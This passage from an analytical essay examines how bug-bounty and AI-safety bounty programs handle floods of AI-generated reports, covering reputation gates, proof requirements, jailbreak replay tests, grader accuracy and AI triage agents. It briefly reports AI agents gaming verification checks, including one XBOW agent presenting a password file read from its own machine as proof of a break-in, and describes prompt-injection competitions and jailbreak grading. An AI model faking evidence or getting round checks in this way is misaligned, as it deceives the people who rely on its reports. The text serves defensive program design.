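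An account with a long record can also file many bad reports before a reputation gate stops it. One with 50 resolved reports and nothing else could send 50 more that close as not applicable before its Signal fell below 1. At 20 minutes each, those would take a triager almost 17 hours. The score also changes only when a report closes, so if someone files 200 reports in an afternoon, all of them are admitted on the old score. A limit on how many reports one person can have waiting would prevent this.

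### What platforms do with a record

Oyama and colleagues list several rules that platforms and programs have adopted since 2023. The table adds the identity and review rules that Bugcrowd announced in March 2026.

| Organization | Rule | Effect on a newcomer with one real finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Node.js | No reports from new researchers without a Signal | Must build a record elsewhere first |
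| Immunefi | One report every 24 hours until the first paid one | None |
| Code4rena | The lower the score, the tighter the limit on submissions | Usually none |
| Sherlock | No payout below a minimum number and share of valid reports | May have to wait for the money |
| Bugcrowd | Identity check after 10 invalid reports; review after 10 in a row | None |

Node.js introduced its rule in February 2026, weeks before it lost funding for its rewards. Anyone using its report counts to study the effect of ending payments would have to separate that effect from the rule's.

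Immunefi's limit hardly hinders an honest beginner. It is more of a nuisance for a newcomer with 50 real findings, who would need 50 days to submit them all unless Immunefi's client paid for an early one. A script using one new account can still send 30 reports a month, which take 10 hours to check, and a hundred accounts can send enough to take 1,000 hours.

Sherlock's rule, which dates from July 2023, gives senders a reason to filter their reports, as a deposit does, but without asking for money in advance. Suppose a sender submits 100 reports, 5 of them valid and worth $1,000 each. With no rule, the sender earns $5,000. If payment required a valid share of 20% (an invented figure), the sender would have to hold back at least 75 of the 95 invalid reports to earn anything. The rule saves no time on the reports that are submitted, because someone still has to read each one to know whether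 it is valid.

Bugcrowd's two counts of ten have different effects. Among reporters who are right 5% of the time, 60% will get their first ten reports all wrong, compared with about 6% of those who are right 25% of the time. But if everything unconfirmed counts as invalid, a reporter who is right 25% of the time and sends 100 reports has about a 79% chance of getting ten wrong in a row at some point. Bugcrowd sensibly reviews the account first, and may then suspend it for 30 days if the reporter was sending automated or AI-generated reports without enough checking.

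The identity check depends on the total number of invalid reports, so even a very good researcher who sends enough of them will have to take it. The check happens once and need not take long. The bigger weakness is that every new account can send nine invalid reports before the check, so a thousand accounts could use up 3,000 hours of triage.

Bugcrowd permanently bans accounts for "submission farming", meaning bulk low-effort reporting. It also acts against people who use automation to claim common types of flaw when a program launches, before showing any impact. Even correct claims can do harm, because a researcher who takes a day to test the same flaw may find that their report is now a duplicate.

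### The price of a free name

Daniel Stenberg's bans at curl failed because people came back the next day under new names. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analyzed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, strangers meet repeatedly, and each can cooperate or take advantage of the other. A player with a bad reputation can freely return under a new name.

If everyone trusted newcomers, a cheat could take advantage of someone, discard the name and start again under a new one. So people have to treat newcomers, even honest ones, worse than those with good records for a while. Friedman and Resnick showed that no other arrangement does substantially better when anyone can take a new name for free. The distrust is inefficient, since most newcomers may be honest, but without it a good record would bring no advantage.

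A bounty program therefore can't impose a penalty larger than the advantage an old account has over a new one. If new and old accounts can both submit ten reports a day, a banned sender loses only the time it takes to register again. Immunefi's limit makes a ban somewhat harsher, because the replacement account starts at one report a day.

Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to make newcomers more trustworthy. One is an entry fee. The other is an intermediary that gives each person a single identifier for life without revealing who the person is, so a banned user could not get another.

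HackerOne has required identity verification for bounty submissions since the third quarter of 2026. This similarly makes it harder for one person to use many accounts, but reporters have to identify themselves to the platform. Verification doesn't show whether a report is true. It is mainly useful because it makes the other rules harder to evade, so a program can be more generous to new accounts.

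### One threshold for different reporters

Aron Laszka, Mingyi Zhao and Jens Grossklags (2016) modeled how filtering affects reporters' behavior in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*. In the model, reporters can spend effort checking their findings before they submit, but they tend to check too little because the organization has to read the false reports. An accuracy threshold, which admits only reporters whose share of valid reports is high enough, makes them check more.

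Checking a finding is easier for some researchers than for others. Suppose that triaging a false report costs the program $50. One researcher tests websites and can rule out a false finding for $10. Another studies a component that is difficult to run outside the company, so ruling one out costs $80. It makes sense for the website tester to check their own findings and for the program to check the other researcher's. A threshold high enough to make the tester careful would require the other researcher to spend $80 to save the program $50, or to stop reporting.

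Laszka and colleagues proposed rewarding validation instead, so that each reporter can choose how much to validate. In the example, the program could pay a bonus that shrinks by $50 for every false report. The website tester would check everything, and the other researcher would accept the smaller bonus. The program would have to pay for the bonuses, but it would keep a researcher whom a threshold might drive away.

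Zhao, Laszka and Grossklags (2017) later studied bounty platform data and policies for improving the platforms in *Devising Effective Policies for Bug-Bounty Platforms and Security Vulnerability Discovery*. Both papers predate language models that can write a convincing false report. Reducing the effort of checking should help both the website tester and the other researcher, but it also makes it easier to build a respectable record with trivial findings.

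A higher validity rate after a platform adds a gate is weak evidence that the gate was worthwhile. In a numerical example from the model by Oyama and colleagues, new entry costs reduce the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. Each remaining expert's probability of being the first to find a given severe flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, but the group as a whole finds less. A platform that tracked only the success rate per researcher would see this as an improvement.

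### What happened to the macOS flaw

In June 2026, Apple began limiting how many new reports a researcher can have open at once, although the press did not report the change until August. A researcher who reaches the limit faces a 30-day cooling-off period but can request a higher limit, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*. Apple did not specify the limit in its statement.

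The Financial Times learned of the limit from Bynario, a seven-person Italian security company that had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in macOS in three weeks. Bynario said the limit stopped it from reporting a way to take full control of a Mac. Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, identified this as a flaw in Screen Sharing with an estimated black-market value of $100,000 to $200,000.

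Press accounts disagree about how many reports Bynario was able to send. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) counts eight in 2025 and five in 2026 before the block. TechSpot says Apple blocked those five. TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* (2026) says Bynario reached the limit by submitting more than 50 bugs, but that is probably the number it found, not the number it sent.

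Bynario reported the Screen Sharing flaw to Apple before July 27, according to the timeline in Calif's *No Country for Old Passwords*, and Apple fixed it on July 27, about a week before the press coverage. TechRadar writes that Apple had contacted Bynario directly. It is unclear how long the limit delayed the report. 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* says that Apple got in touch because of the Financial Times' reporting and was still reviewing a full-control exploit in August. Either that exploit was different from the Screen Sharing flaw or some of the coverage treated two findings as one.

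The flaw was serious, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10, but Fitzl explains in *Inside the screensharingd bugs* that an attacker needed the password for an old remote-access option, which the Mac's owner had to have turned on. A worse Screen Sharing flaw let attackers in without a password. Apple fixed that one in an emergency update on August 6 and credited Bynario's co-founder. By August 12, the Dutch cybersecurity agency was reporting attacks that used it to install cryptocurrency miners. There is no evidence that the cap on reports delayed this one. Calif thinks researchers probably found the flaw after a July 29 blog post drew attention to the same code, which would mean Apple received and fixed it in about a week.

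The Apple case is poor evidence about first-time reporters, because Bynario had already reported at least eight flaws, and Apple had patched one of them the previous November. A limit that rose with a researcher's track record might have let Bynario's reports through.

A limit on open reports can also delay real findings. If a report counts as open until a fix ships, a real one can occupy a slot for months, while a fabricated one frees its slot as soon as a triager rejects it. If the limit is five and real flaws take 60 days to fix, someone with 50 real findings would have to wait 540 days to submit the last five. Programs could fix much of this by counting only reports that nobody has reviewed yet, or by letting researchers swap a waiting report for a more urgent one.

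A separate 9to5Mac opinion piece argues that researchers shouldn't have a submission cap because attackers don't have one. But Apple still has a person confirm every report, so without a cap Bynario's best exploit might have waited behind its other 49 findings and thousands of other people's. A cap at least makes researchers choose what to send first, though they can choose well only if they know about it before they use up their slots.

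### Trials, vouching and appeals

A program can ask newcomers for a few trial reports and admit anyone who gets at least one confirmed. A careful newcomer might be right 60% of the time and a careless one 5%.

| Trial reports allowed | Careful newcomers admitted | Careless newcomers admitted | Maximum triage per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 94% | 14% | 1 hour |
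| 5 | 99% | 23% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 10 | More than 99% | 40% | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Three trials look like a good compromise here. With only one, the program would turn away two in five careful newcomers. But the last column shows the cost per person only if people can't open extra accounts, so trials work best alongside an identity check or a small deposit.

Vouching requires less of the program than trials do. An established researcher vouches for a newcomer, who can then skip the trials. The researcher has to risk something, and a normal Signal penalty is too small. If someone with 100 reports and a Signal of 4 took a spam penalty for a newcomer's bad report, their score would fall only to 3.9. Losing the right to vouch after one or two bad referrals would be a stronger incentive. Vouching mostly helps people who already know other researchers, though, so the program also needs other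 ways to admit newcomers.

Appeals help when someone has made a mistake. Bugcrowd will consider reinstating a banned account if its owner formally appeals and proves that one person operates it. Apple lets researchers request a higher limit "at any time", but it is unclear whether Bynario had asked or how quickly Apple answers. An appeal about a dangerous flaw is useful only if someone reads it within days. If researchers used a short form to describe the worst thing an attacker could do and attached a recording of it, staff could pick out urgent appeals without reviewing the whole report.

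### Bought accounts and unequal treatment

An account is worth money once its record gets its reports read. If an account with 50 resolved reports could send 50 bad ones before losing access, and each had a 1% chance at a $1,000 bounty, the bad reports would be worth about $500 in total. Someone interested only in bounties wouldn't pay more than that for the account, but a company collecting triage verdicts to train its own AI might. Identity checks make a sale harder, but the owner can still pass the check and then let someone else use the account. Giving recent reports more weight than old ones would limit the damage, because a few bad reports would lower the standing of even an account with a long record.

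Identity checks also exclude honest people. Some researchers live in countries whose residents a platform cannot accept, and others don't want to give a company their passport, perhaps because their employer or government dislikes this kind of work. Bugcrowd's requirement that an individual own and operate the account is also awkward for a small team like Bynario.

Reputation scores can also reinforce themselves. HackerOne uses researcher history to route reports and to distinguish a trusted researcher from "a newly created account backed solely by automated tooling", as Lee writes. This is gentler than a ban, and HackerOne says it also uses the data to find promising newcomers. But if analysts spend less time on reports from low-scoring researchers, they will misunderstand and reject more of them, which will lower those researchers' scores further. A program could check for this by having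 a second analyst review a sample of rejected reports without seeing the researcher's name, country or score. If the second analyst accepts many of the newcomers' reports, the score is influencing the verdict.

### Vetting people who look for jailbreaks

Most of the largest AI safety rewards are open only to people the company has approved. This vetting is a reputation gate that applicants must pass before submitting anything, usually based on their résumés. For biology jailbreaks, vetting also controls who handles dangerous material, so a company would have reason to do it even without spam.

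A record of finding software bugs is an imperfect guide to who will find a jailbreak. Finding a flaw in a website usually involves reading code or tampering with the requests a browser sends. A jailbreak may depend on an odd way of framing a question, a language the classifier handles badly, or enough knowledge of chemistry to break a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. A linguist or a teacher who has spent months talking to chatbots may be good at this but have no Signal. A good record does show that someone describes findings accurately and doesn't exaggerate, which is useful for any kind of report.

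Four people finished Anthropic's public challenge in a week in February 2025, while nobody had finished its earlier test in two months. The two groups attacked different versions of the system, so the results don't prove that open entry works better.

The four who succeeded were only 1.2% of the challenge's participants. If Anthropic had required a software record that three-quarters of participants lacked, and having one made no difference to their chances of success, there would have been a 32% chance of excluding all four and more than a 99% chance of excluding at least one. These chances would be lower if software experience helps people find jailbreaks. A company could test that by comparing the success rates of participants with and without such experience, and Anthropic already has the data to do so.

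A trial suits this work better than a résumé. In a test environment like the one the Effective Altruism Forum post suggests, people without credentials could attack an older model using harmless stand-in questions. Those who succeed could then apply for the biology program and go through its identity and security checks. A person would need to review only the successful attempts, so the company could allow many more than three attempts.

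The open programs have more use for caps. If the company allowed each reporter only three open reports, someone with 1,000 working variants of a prompt would have to pick three, which would cut the first review from 333 hours to one. The three might all exploit the same weakness, so the company should let the reporter describe the other methods in a sentence each, then request reports on the ones that look different. It also needs an exception to the cap for jailbreaks already spreading online.

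Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program runs on HackerOne, so its reporters presumably have to verify their identity. Some of the best-known jailbreakers publish under pseudonyms and may refuse. An intermediary like the one Friedman and Resnick described could confirm that each reporter has only one account without telling Anthropic who they are. That would stop banned users from returning, but it wouldn't be enough for a biology program whose staff need to know exactly who has the test questions.

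## Requiring proof and replaying the attack

A newcomer with no record and no money for a deposit can still send a working demonstration. Someone who has found a real flaw has usually triggered it already, so writing a proof of concept might take half an hour. To demonstrate a false report, the sender would first have to find a real flaw. This meets Spence's condition unusually well, because the effort required depends mostly on whether the report is true.

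Language models have made both reports and demonstrations easier to produce, but a model can build a working demonstration only if there is a flaw to exploit. The bounty program still has to run each demonstration, because a fake script can print a success message without attacking anything. Triagers should do this only on an isolated machine, since even a genuine script is code from a stranger.

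### What GitHub and Mozilla require

In May 2026, GitHub said it would more strictly require reports to include a working proof of concept that shows what an attacker could achieve. GitHub treats a report as incomplete if it says a flaw "could lead to" harm without demonstrating that harm. Researchers may use any AI tool, but they must check its output before submitting and are accountable for its accuracy. If a finding carries little risk but still leads to a fix, the reporter gets GitHub merchandise instead of money.

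A working demonstration still earns nothing if the finding is out of scope. GitHub, for example, generally treats prompt injection as out of scope when the user chose to give the malicious content to an AI tool.

Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) requires a simple, reproducible test case before a Firefox flaw earns payment. One accepted form is a crash in a special build of the browser that detects memory errors, so the crash confirms the flaw. Mozilla gives reports without credible evidence a much lower priority but doesn't refuse them, so a researcher who has spotted a real flaw but can't trigger it still has some chance of a review. Because outsiders had been racing Mozilla's own automated tools, it also gives those tools seven days to find a flaw first, which means a report can arrive too early to earn money even if its proof is perfect.

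### Proof and validity in 120,918 bug reports

Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied which uses of AI are associated with valid bug reports in *Copilot or Culprit?*. They drew 100 projects at random from 376 popular, active GitHub repositories and added the Linux kernel. These projects received 120,918 bug reports from January 2024 through September 2026. A language model labeled how each reporter had used AI, how complete the report was and whether maintainers had confirmed the bug. A second model repeated the labeling, and three people resolved the disagreements.

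The share of reports involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Those reports were more complete than others from the same project and quarter, but not significantly more likely to be valid.

The researchers then estimated how each use of AI was associated with validity in the 68,773 reports with a clear verdict. They controlled for the project, the quarter, how the bug was found, the completeness of the report, and whether AI had discovered the bug or only helped to report it.

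| What AI helped with | Odds ratio for a valid report | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducing or testing the bug | 2.25 | 1.16 to 4.38 |
| Diagnosing the problem | 1.42 | 1.07 to 1.87 |
| Writing the report | 1.05 | 0.78 to 1.41 |

An odds ratio of 2.25 would raise a 50% chance of being valid to 69%. The interval is wide, and its ends correspond to 54% and 81%. Help with writing made no detectable difference.

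Maintainers nevertheless rejected 8 of 34 AI-generated reproducers (scripts or steps meant to trigger the bug), or 23.53%, against 5.14% of others. The AI-generated sample is small, but the difference is statistically significant. Liu and colleagues suggest that reporters often gave the model too little information about where the failure had occurred, so the reproducers were guesses. The two findings are compatible if many of the rejected reproducers came from people who had never run them.

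The team also submitted 53 reports on bugs that AI had discovered. It reran every reproducer on the latest version of the software and had colleagues check each claim. Maintainers confirmed 37 of the 53 and rejected two. Across the whole dataset, maintainers had confirmed 25.51% of AI-discovered reports, but this comparison makes the team's method look more effective than it is. All of the team's bugs came from fuzzing, which runs a program on generated inputs until one makes it fail, so each bug came with a failing input. About half of the other AI-discovered reports came from reading source code.

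The study covers public issue trackers, where most reports describe ordinary bugs, so it provides little evidence about private vulnerability reports or the effect of a reward. It can identify AI use only from the discussion, so reporters who hid it are in the comparison group. Maintainers had reached no clear verdict on 49% of the AI-involved reports. The results are also correlational. Real bugs are easier to reproduce, so a report's validity may explain its successful reproduction more than AI's help explains its validity. That would weaken a claim that AI makes reports more accurate, but not the case for requiring proof, which depends on real bugs being easier to reproduce.

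### XBOW's planted secrets

XBOW, a company whose AI agents look for flaws in websites, doesn't treat an agent's report of a flaw as proof that the flaw exists. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, explains why using the example of a test for a rare disease. The same arithmetic applies to code. If an agent examines 10,000 places, one of which is vulnerable, and a model judges each with 99% accuracy, the model will probably flag the real flaw along with about 100 false ones.

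Letting the agent run commands doesn't solve this. One XBOW agent offered the contents of a password file as evidence that it had broken into a server, but it had read the file on its own machine.

XBOW instead asks the agent for evidence that ordinary code can check. XBOW may plant a long random string where no outsider should be able to read it. If the agent returns the string, the flaw is real. For a database flaw, the agent supplies two requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and another that should make it pause for five. XBOW's code sends both and times the replies.

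These checks can fail too. Agents tricked XBOW's check for one common web flaw three times, once with a link that ran the test code without involving the target site. A random string is harder to fake because the agent can't guess it. Asking for stronger proof lets through fewer false claims but also causes the program to miss more real flaws. For example, when an agent claims it can read any file on a server, the program can ask for one well-known file or, more strictly, for a script that fetches whatever file the checker names.

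XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the results of nearly 1,060 reports to bounties on HackerOne. Programs had resolved 130 and accepted another 303. They had closed 36 as not applicable, mostly at XBOW's own request, and marked 208 as duplicates and 209 as informative. Of the 886 reports with one of these outcomes, 4% were not applicable and 47% were duplicates or informative. Requiring proof had nearly eliminated fabricated reports, but duplicates and informative reports still reached the queue. The checks were not solely responsible for these results, because XBOW's staff reviewed every report before sending it and some of the checks use a language model.

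A planted secret would also work for some AI safety bounties. A company could put a random string in a test user's mailbox and let researchers try to make an AI agent send it to them. If the string arrives, the agent has leaked private data, and nobody needs to judge the wording of its answer.

### Grading 1.8 million attacks

The security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested automatic grading in a public competition from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports almost 2,000 participants, about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes, a rate of 3.4%. The attacks targeted 22 models in 44 simulated settings, including one in which an assistant had access to medical records.

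Automated systems judged the submissions first, and experts from the UK institute and its US counterpart were available for appeals. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 1.8 million attempts by hand would have taken 600,000 hours, or about 300 working years. The initial judgments were probably not strict enough for every purpose, since the organizers used a stricter AI judge to filter the successful attacks before building a benchmark from them.

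*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition whose grading resembled XBOW's. In most scenarios, ordinary code checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a language model scored whether its reply hid this from the user. The 464 participants had about 272,000 chats and submitted 67,634 attacks for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded.

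The organizers reran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, and many failed on the model they had originally worked on. The rerun success rate was 50% or more for the Claude and GPT models, and similar for some weaker ones. Participants could try an attack repeatedly and request judging after seeing a response they liked, so an attack needed to work only once. If someone tries 100 attacks that each work 10% of the time, about ten will succeed, but each of those ten has only a 10% chance of working again. A bounty program should therefore ignore the reporter's own successful run when it measures reliability.

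Competitions like these are easier to grade than an open bounty because the organizers build the setting and decide in advance what counts as success. Gray Swan is now running a three-week public bounty for prompt injection against agent software in commercial use, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI company co-sponsoring the bounty.

### A replay test for jailbreaks

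For a jailbreak, the equivalent of running the proof of concept is a replay test, in which the company runs the submitted jailbreak again on a fixed copy of the system to see how often it works. A program could do this in five steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the model, its classifiers and its settings as they were when the report arrived.
2. Fix the set of forbidden questions, and what counts as answering each one, before anyone submits.
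3. Run the jailbreak *n* times on each question, always in a clean session with no earlier chat, stored memory or custom instructions.
4. Grade every answer against the fixed criteria.
5. Accept the jailbreak if its success rate reaches a published threshold.

The first step protects reporters whose attacks stop working after a model update. In tests by Dziemian and colleagues, 45% of a sample of attacks worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The company can use the frozen copy to decide on payment and the current system to decide how urgent the fix is.

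For the second step, the company must decide whether to publish the questions. If it does, researchers can test their jailbreaks before submitting, but they may tailor a method to those ten questions. If it keeps them secret, researchers can't tell whether they have met the standard. The company could instead release ten practice questions and grade on ten others of similar difficulty. A method that works on nine of the practice questions but only two of the hidden ones is probably not universal.

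Replays are cheap compared with a reviewer's time, but many submissions could still be expensive to test. Fifty runs on each of ten questions produce 500 answers. If each answer costs 5 cents to generate and grade (an invented figure), testing one jailbreak costs $25, and testing a thousand fabricated ones costs $25,000. The company could start with ten runs on one question of the reporter's choice and reject any jailbreak that fails all ten, which would cut the cost of a thousand fabrications to $500. A jailbreak that works 60% of the time on that question would be wrongly rejected only about once in 10,000 tests.

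### How many replays a 50% rule needs

Suppose a program requires success at least half the time, as OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* does for prompt injection. If a jailbreak's true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, its chance of passing is the chance of at least *n*/2 successes in *n* runs:

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = n/2 to k = n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* runs succeed.

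| True success rate | Chance of passing with 10 runs | Chance of passing with 50 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 37% | 10% |
| 50% | 62% | 56% |
| 60% | 83% | 94% |
| 70% | 95% | More than 99% |

With ten runs, the program accepts more than a third of jailbreaks that work 40% of the time and rejects one in six that work 60% of the time. Fifty runs reduce both error rates to 10% or less. No realistic number of runs can reliably show which side of 50% a jailbreak falls on if its success rate is almost exactly that, so the program could pay part of the reward for results close to 50%.

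Letting reporters retry weakens the test. If a jailbreak works 40% of the time and a reporter submits three slightly reworded versions, the chance that at least one passes is 75% with ten runs per version and 27% with fifty. A program could count near-identical versions as one submission and combine their results.

Applying the rule to each question separately is much stricter than it looks. Suppose a jailbreak works 60% of the time on each of ten questions, so it meets the standard on all of them. With ten runs per question, it has only a 16% chance of passing all ten, and with fifty runs, 55%. Averaging across the questions avoids this problem, but a jailbreak that always works on five questions and never on the other five also averages 50%. The company could average the results and also require a lower minimum, such as 30%, on each question.

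*The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends far fewer runs, at least three, for a different purpose. It tested whether models with 7 to 12 billion parameters would refuse harmful requests, and a single run matched the verdict from several runs 92.5% of the time. Three runs are reasonable for a benchmark in which models answer most requests consistently, but they can't distinguish a jailbreak that works 40% of the time from one that works 60% of the time.

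### Graders that make mistakes in both directions

Replaying a jailbreak 500 times is practical only if software grades the answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic graders with human labels on two sets of answers. The best, JADES, splits a harmful question into parts and scores the answer on each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and it wrongly marked 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed jailbreaks as successes. A simpler grader that gives one overall verdict did worse. In the second set, which left out refusals, 35% of the answers it marked as successes were failures by the human labels. Mu ran most of the graders on a model without the usual safeguards, because an ordinary model might refuse to process the material.

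A grader's agreement with people doesn't show that it can tell right answers from wrong ones. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 answers from models that had chosen to give a harmful-looking but deliberately wrong response. Five grading methods accepted between 57% and 96% of them, and JADES accepted 79%. The researchers didn't check that every answer was wrong, so the true error rates may be somewhat lower.

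A grader like this could make the 50% rule fail. Suppose a jailbreak always produces convincing nonsense and the grader accepts 58% of such answers, with independent errors. The jailbreak would pass a fifty-run test about 90% of the time, and more runs would make this wrong verdict more likely.

Wu and colleagues built a grader that breaks an answer into steps, looks up each step on the web and checks that the steps are in a workable order. It still accepted 42% of the deliberately wrong answers. It would also be awkward for a biology bounty, because the company would be sending pieces of a dangerous procedure to a search engine. A private reference library would avoid that, but specialists would have to assemble it.

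Small graders can make the opposite mistake. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), graders with 8 or 9 billion parameters marked 1.0% of the answers in one collection as harmful, while a reference model marked 24.8%. Such a grader catches at most about one success in 25, so even a jailbreak that works every time would fail the test. One small grader marked none of 900 answers as a success, yet its labels matched the reference model's on 78% of them because most were plain refusals. A program can catch both kinds of error by testing the grader on answers that specialists have already marked, including correct ones, refusals and plausible nonsense.

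### When the proof would be an attack

GitGuardian, a company that finds leaked passwords and keys, reported private keys that belonged to valid website certificates. An attacker with such a key may be able to impersonate the site or intercept its traffic. The bounty platforms' triagers asked for a proof of concept every time, according to GitGuardian's *Your Secrets Need a VDP, Not Just a Bug Bounty*. Providing one would have required decrypting real traffic or impersonating a live service, which could be illegal. Triagers closed most of the reports as informative, and none of the companies revoked the certificates. GitGuardian eventually asked the certificates' issuers to revoke them.

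GitGuardian's complaint is fair, though it sells leak detection and so has an interest in companies taking leaks seriously. The triagers could have asked only for proof that the private key matched the public certificate. Anyone holding the key can show this without touching anyone's traffic, and a match is enough reason to revoke the certificate.

AI safety programs face the same problem when a full demonstration would cause harm. A reporter shouldn't have to make a pathogen to show that a chatbot's instructions are correct, or hijack a real customer's agent to show that an attack works. For agents, the company can supply test accounts and fake data. For biology, the reporter can submit only the prompts, and the company can generate the answers on its own computers, so that fewer copies of a dangerous answer exist. The reporter will usually have seen some answers while developing the jailbreak,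 but doesn't need to store them or send them through a bounty platform.

### Failures too rare to replay

Some dangerous behavior is too rare for a replay test. Suppose an agent working on long tasks deletes a user's files once in every 1,000 runs. The company would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, and if each run takes an hour, that is 3,000 hours of computing. The failure would also fall short of a 50% rule, however many users it affected.

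The company's own records may be better evidence. A reporter could submit the session ID, and the company could look up what the agent did. That would take minutes, and a reporter can't easily fake a record stored on the company's servers. This works only if the company keeps such records and the user agrees to let staff read them.

The company could also replay only the end of the session. Suppose the failure requires two unlikely events, the first with a 1 in 50 chance and the second 1 in 20. If the company restores the session to the point just after the first event, it needs only 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Reproducing the failure would confirm that the agent can fail from that point, but the company would still need its usage records to estimate how often ordinary users reach it.

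## Letting AI systems sort the reports

Running a proof of concept shows whether an attack works, but someone first has to read the report, work out what the submitter claims and decide what to run. At several software bounties, AI systems now do much of this reading. Some only advise the person who decides on each report, while others close reports on their own.

### The steps of an automated pipeline

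Take a report that a shop's website shows customers each other's invoices. An automated pipeline could handle it in seven steps:

1. Check whether the program's rules cover the shop's site and this kind of flaw.
2. Search earlier reports for the same flaw.
3. Reduce the report to claims that someone can test, such as "any customer can read any invoice".
4. Compare those claims with the shop's code or documentation.
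5. Try the reporter's steps on an isolated copy of the shop, using test accounts.
6. Estimate the severity and set the report's place in the queue.
7. Close the report, or hand it to a person along with the evidence.

A model makes decisions when it can close reports at step 7, and also at any earlier step where a negative result ends the process. A wrong duplicate match wastes a minute if an analyst sees the report next to the supposed original, but the program may lose a real finding if the match closes the report automatically. Even a priority score can work as a rejection, because a report at the bottom of an overloaded queue may stay unread for months.

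Intigriti's tool flags likely duplicates and out-of-scope reports, but the triager decides whether to agree, override or escalate, according to *How Triage Assist is raising the bar in crowdsourced security* (Bogaerts, 2026). Bugcrowd uses a model to prioritize reports and says the model identifies the most severe ones with 98% accuracy. Bugcrowd's triagers still review every automated result by hand, so a mistake should delay a critical report without losing it.

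HackerOne lets software decide which engineering team gets a report. With a 90% confidence cutoff, the software was right 91% of the time across more than 100 reports, according to HackerOne's *How We Reached 91% Automated Routing Accuracy in Exposure Management*. When it is wrong, someone has to forward the report, but a 9% error rate would be much more serious if the software were closing reports.

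### Elastic's agent

HackerOne's AI screens the reports first, and those that fail never reach Elastic's triage agent. The agent advises on every report it receives, and a person makes the final decision.

The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude and works through eight stages, on a machine that executes no code from the report. Elastic considers the third stage the most important. In that stage, the agent checks who could realistically carry out the attack, whether that person already has equivalent access, and whether the attack needs an unusual configuration. A second Claude process then assesses the report independently before it receives the first analysis. If the two assessments fundamentally differ, the report goes straight to an engineer.

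When a report seems worth testing, a separate machine tries to reproduce the flaw, and about half of these attempts confirm it. Each machine shuts down within 30 minutes. A typical report costs about $2.

Much of the agent's accuracy comes from rules about Elastic's products. For example, a single request that crashes a server is a valid finding, but flooding a server with thousands of requests is out of scope. About 40% of the denial-of-service reports Elastic receives describe flooding. The agent also gets the historical acceptance rate for each type of flaw and demands stronger evidence for types that Elastic rarely accepts. This improved accuracy more than any other change, but it also makes real findings of those types less likely to get through.

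Elastic tested the agent on 764 old reports, and it agreed with the human decision on 85% of them. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the reports were valid. If 15% were valid, a program that rejected every report would also have scored 85%. Elastic had tuned the rules on its full history of more than 3,300 reports, so the agent may do worse on new ones.

Elastic doesn't publish the agent's false-rejection rate, the share of valid reports it would reject, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. After tuning on a sample of 300 reports, the agent judged 84% of them correctly, and 68% of the reports it accepted were valid. About 70% of reports usually fail at the analysis stage. If that was also true of the sample, the agent accepted 90 reports, of which 61 were valid and 29 were not. It made 48 mistakes in all, so the other 19 must have been valid reports that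 it rejected, which is 24% of the 80 valid reports in the sample. If it accepted 40% of the sample instead of 30%, the same arithmetic gives about 11%.

Either figure would be too high for a system that closed reports by itself, and Elastic says it isn't comfortable with AI doing that. How many findings Elastic loses depends on how often its engineers notice that the agent is wrong.

### Splunk, HackerOne and HackenProof

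The software company Splunk has given its AI system slightly more authority. Nitu writes in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* that a report used to take two or three hours to triage, and a complex one five or six. Nitu tested a "skill", a set of instructions that teaches a model about Splunk's products and rules, and found that triage was up to 20 times faster with it. The system posts its verdict to an internal ticket if the evidence meets set requirements, and stops if the evidence is missing or contradictory. A person can change the verdict, and people still decide on bounties and write to researchers.

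Splunk's skill must also have evidence to reject a report. To call a report a duplicate, it has to show that both reports have the same root cause and affect the same operation. This should protect real findings better than a rule that rejects whatever the model cannot confirm.

Nitu declines to give an accuracy figure, sensibly arguing that "99% confidence" means nothing without a known set of cases and a count of the errors. Nitu's own evidence has a similar weakness. Over two months and hundreds of test runs, Nitu corrected the skill's mistakes until the earlier patterns of error stopped appearing. This shows that the corrections fixed those errors, but it is weaker evidence of how the skill handles reports unlike the ones in the tests.

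Between July and September 2026, HackerOne expanded its agents' automatic closing of clear spam, duplicate, informative and not-applicable reports. The agents now process close to 50% of all submissions, and Lee says they match or beat human analysts' accuracy on these simpler verdicts. According to HackerOne's *Hai Triage*, 60% to 80% of submissions are invalid. If that range is right and nearly all the agents' verdicts are correct, the agents handle about 60% to 85% of the invalid reports.

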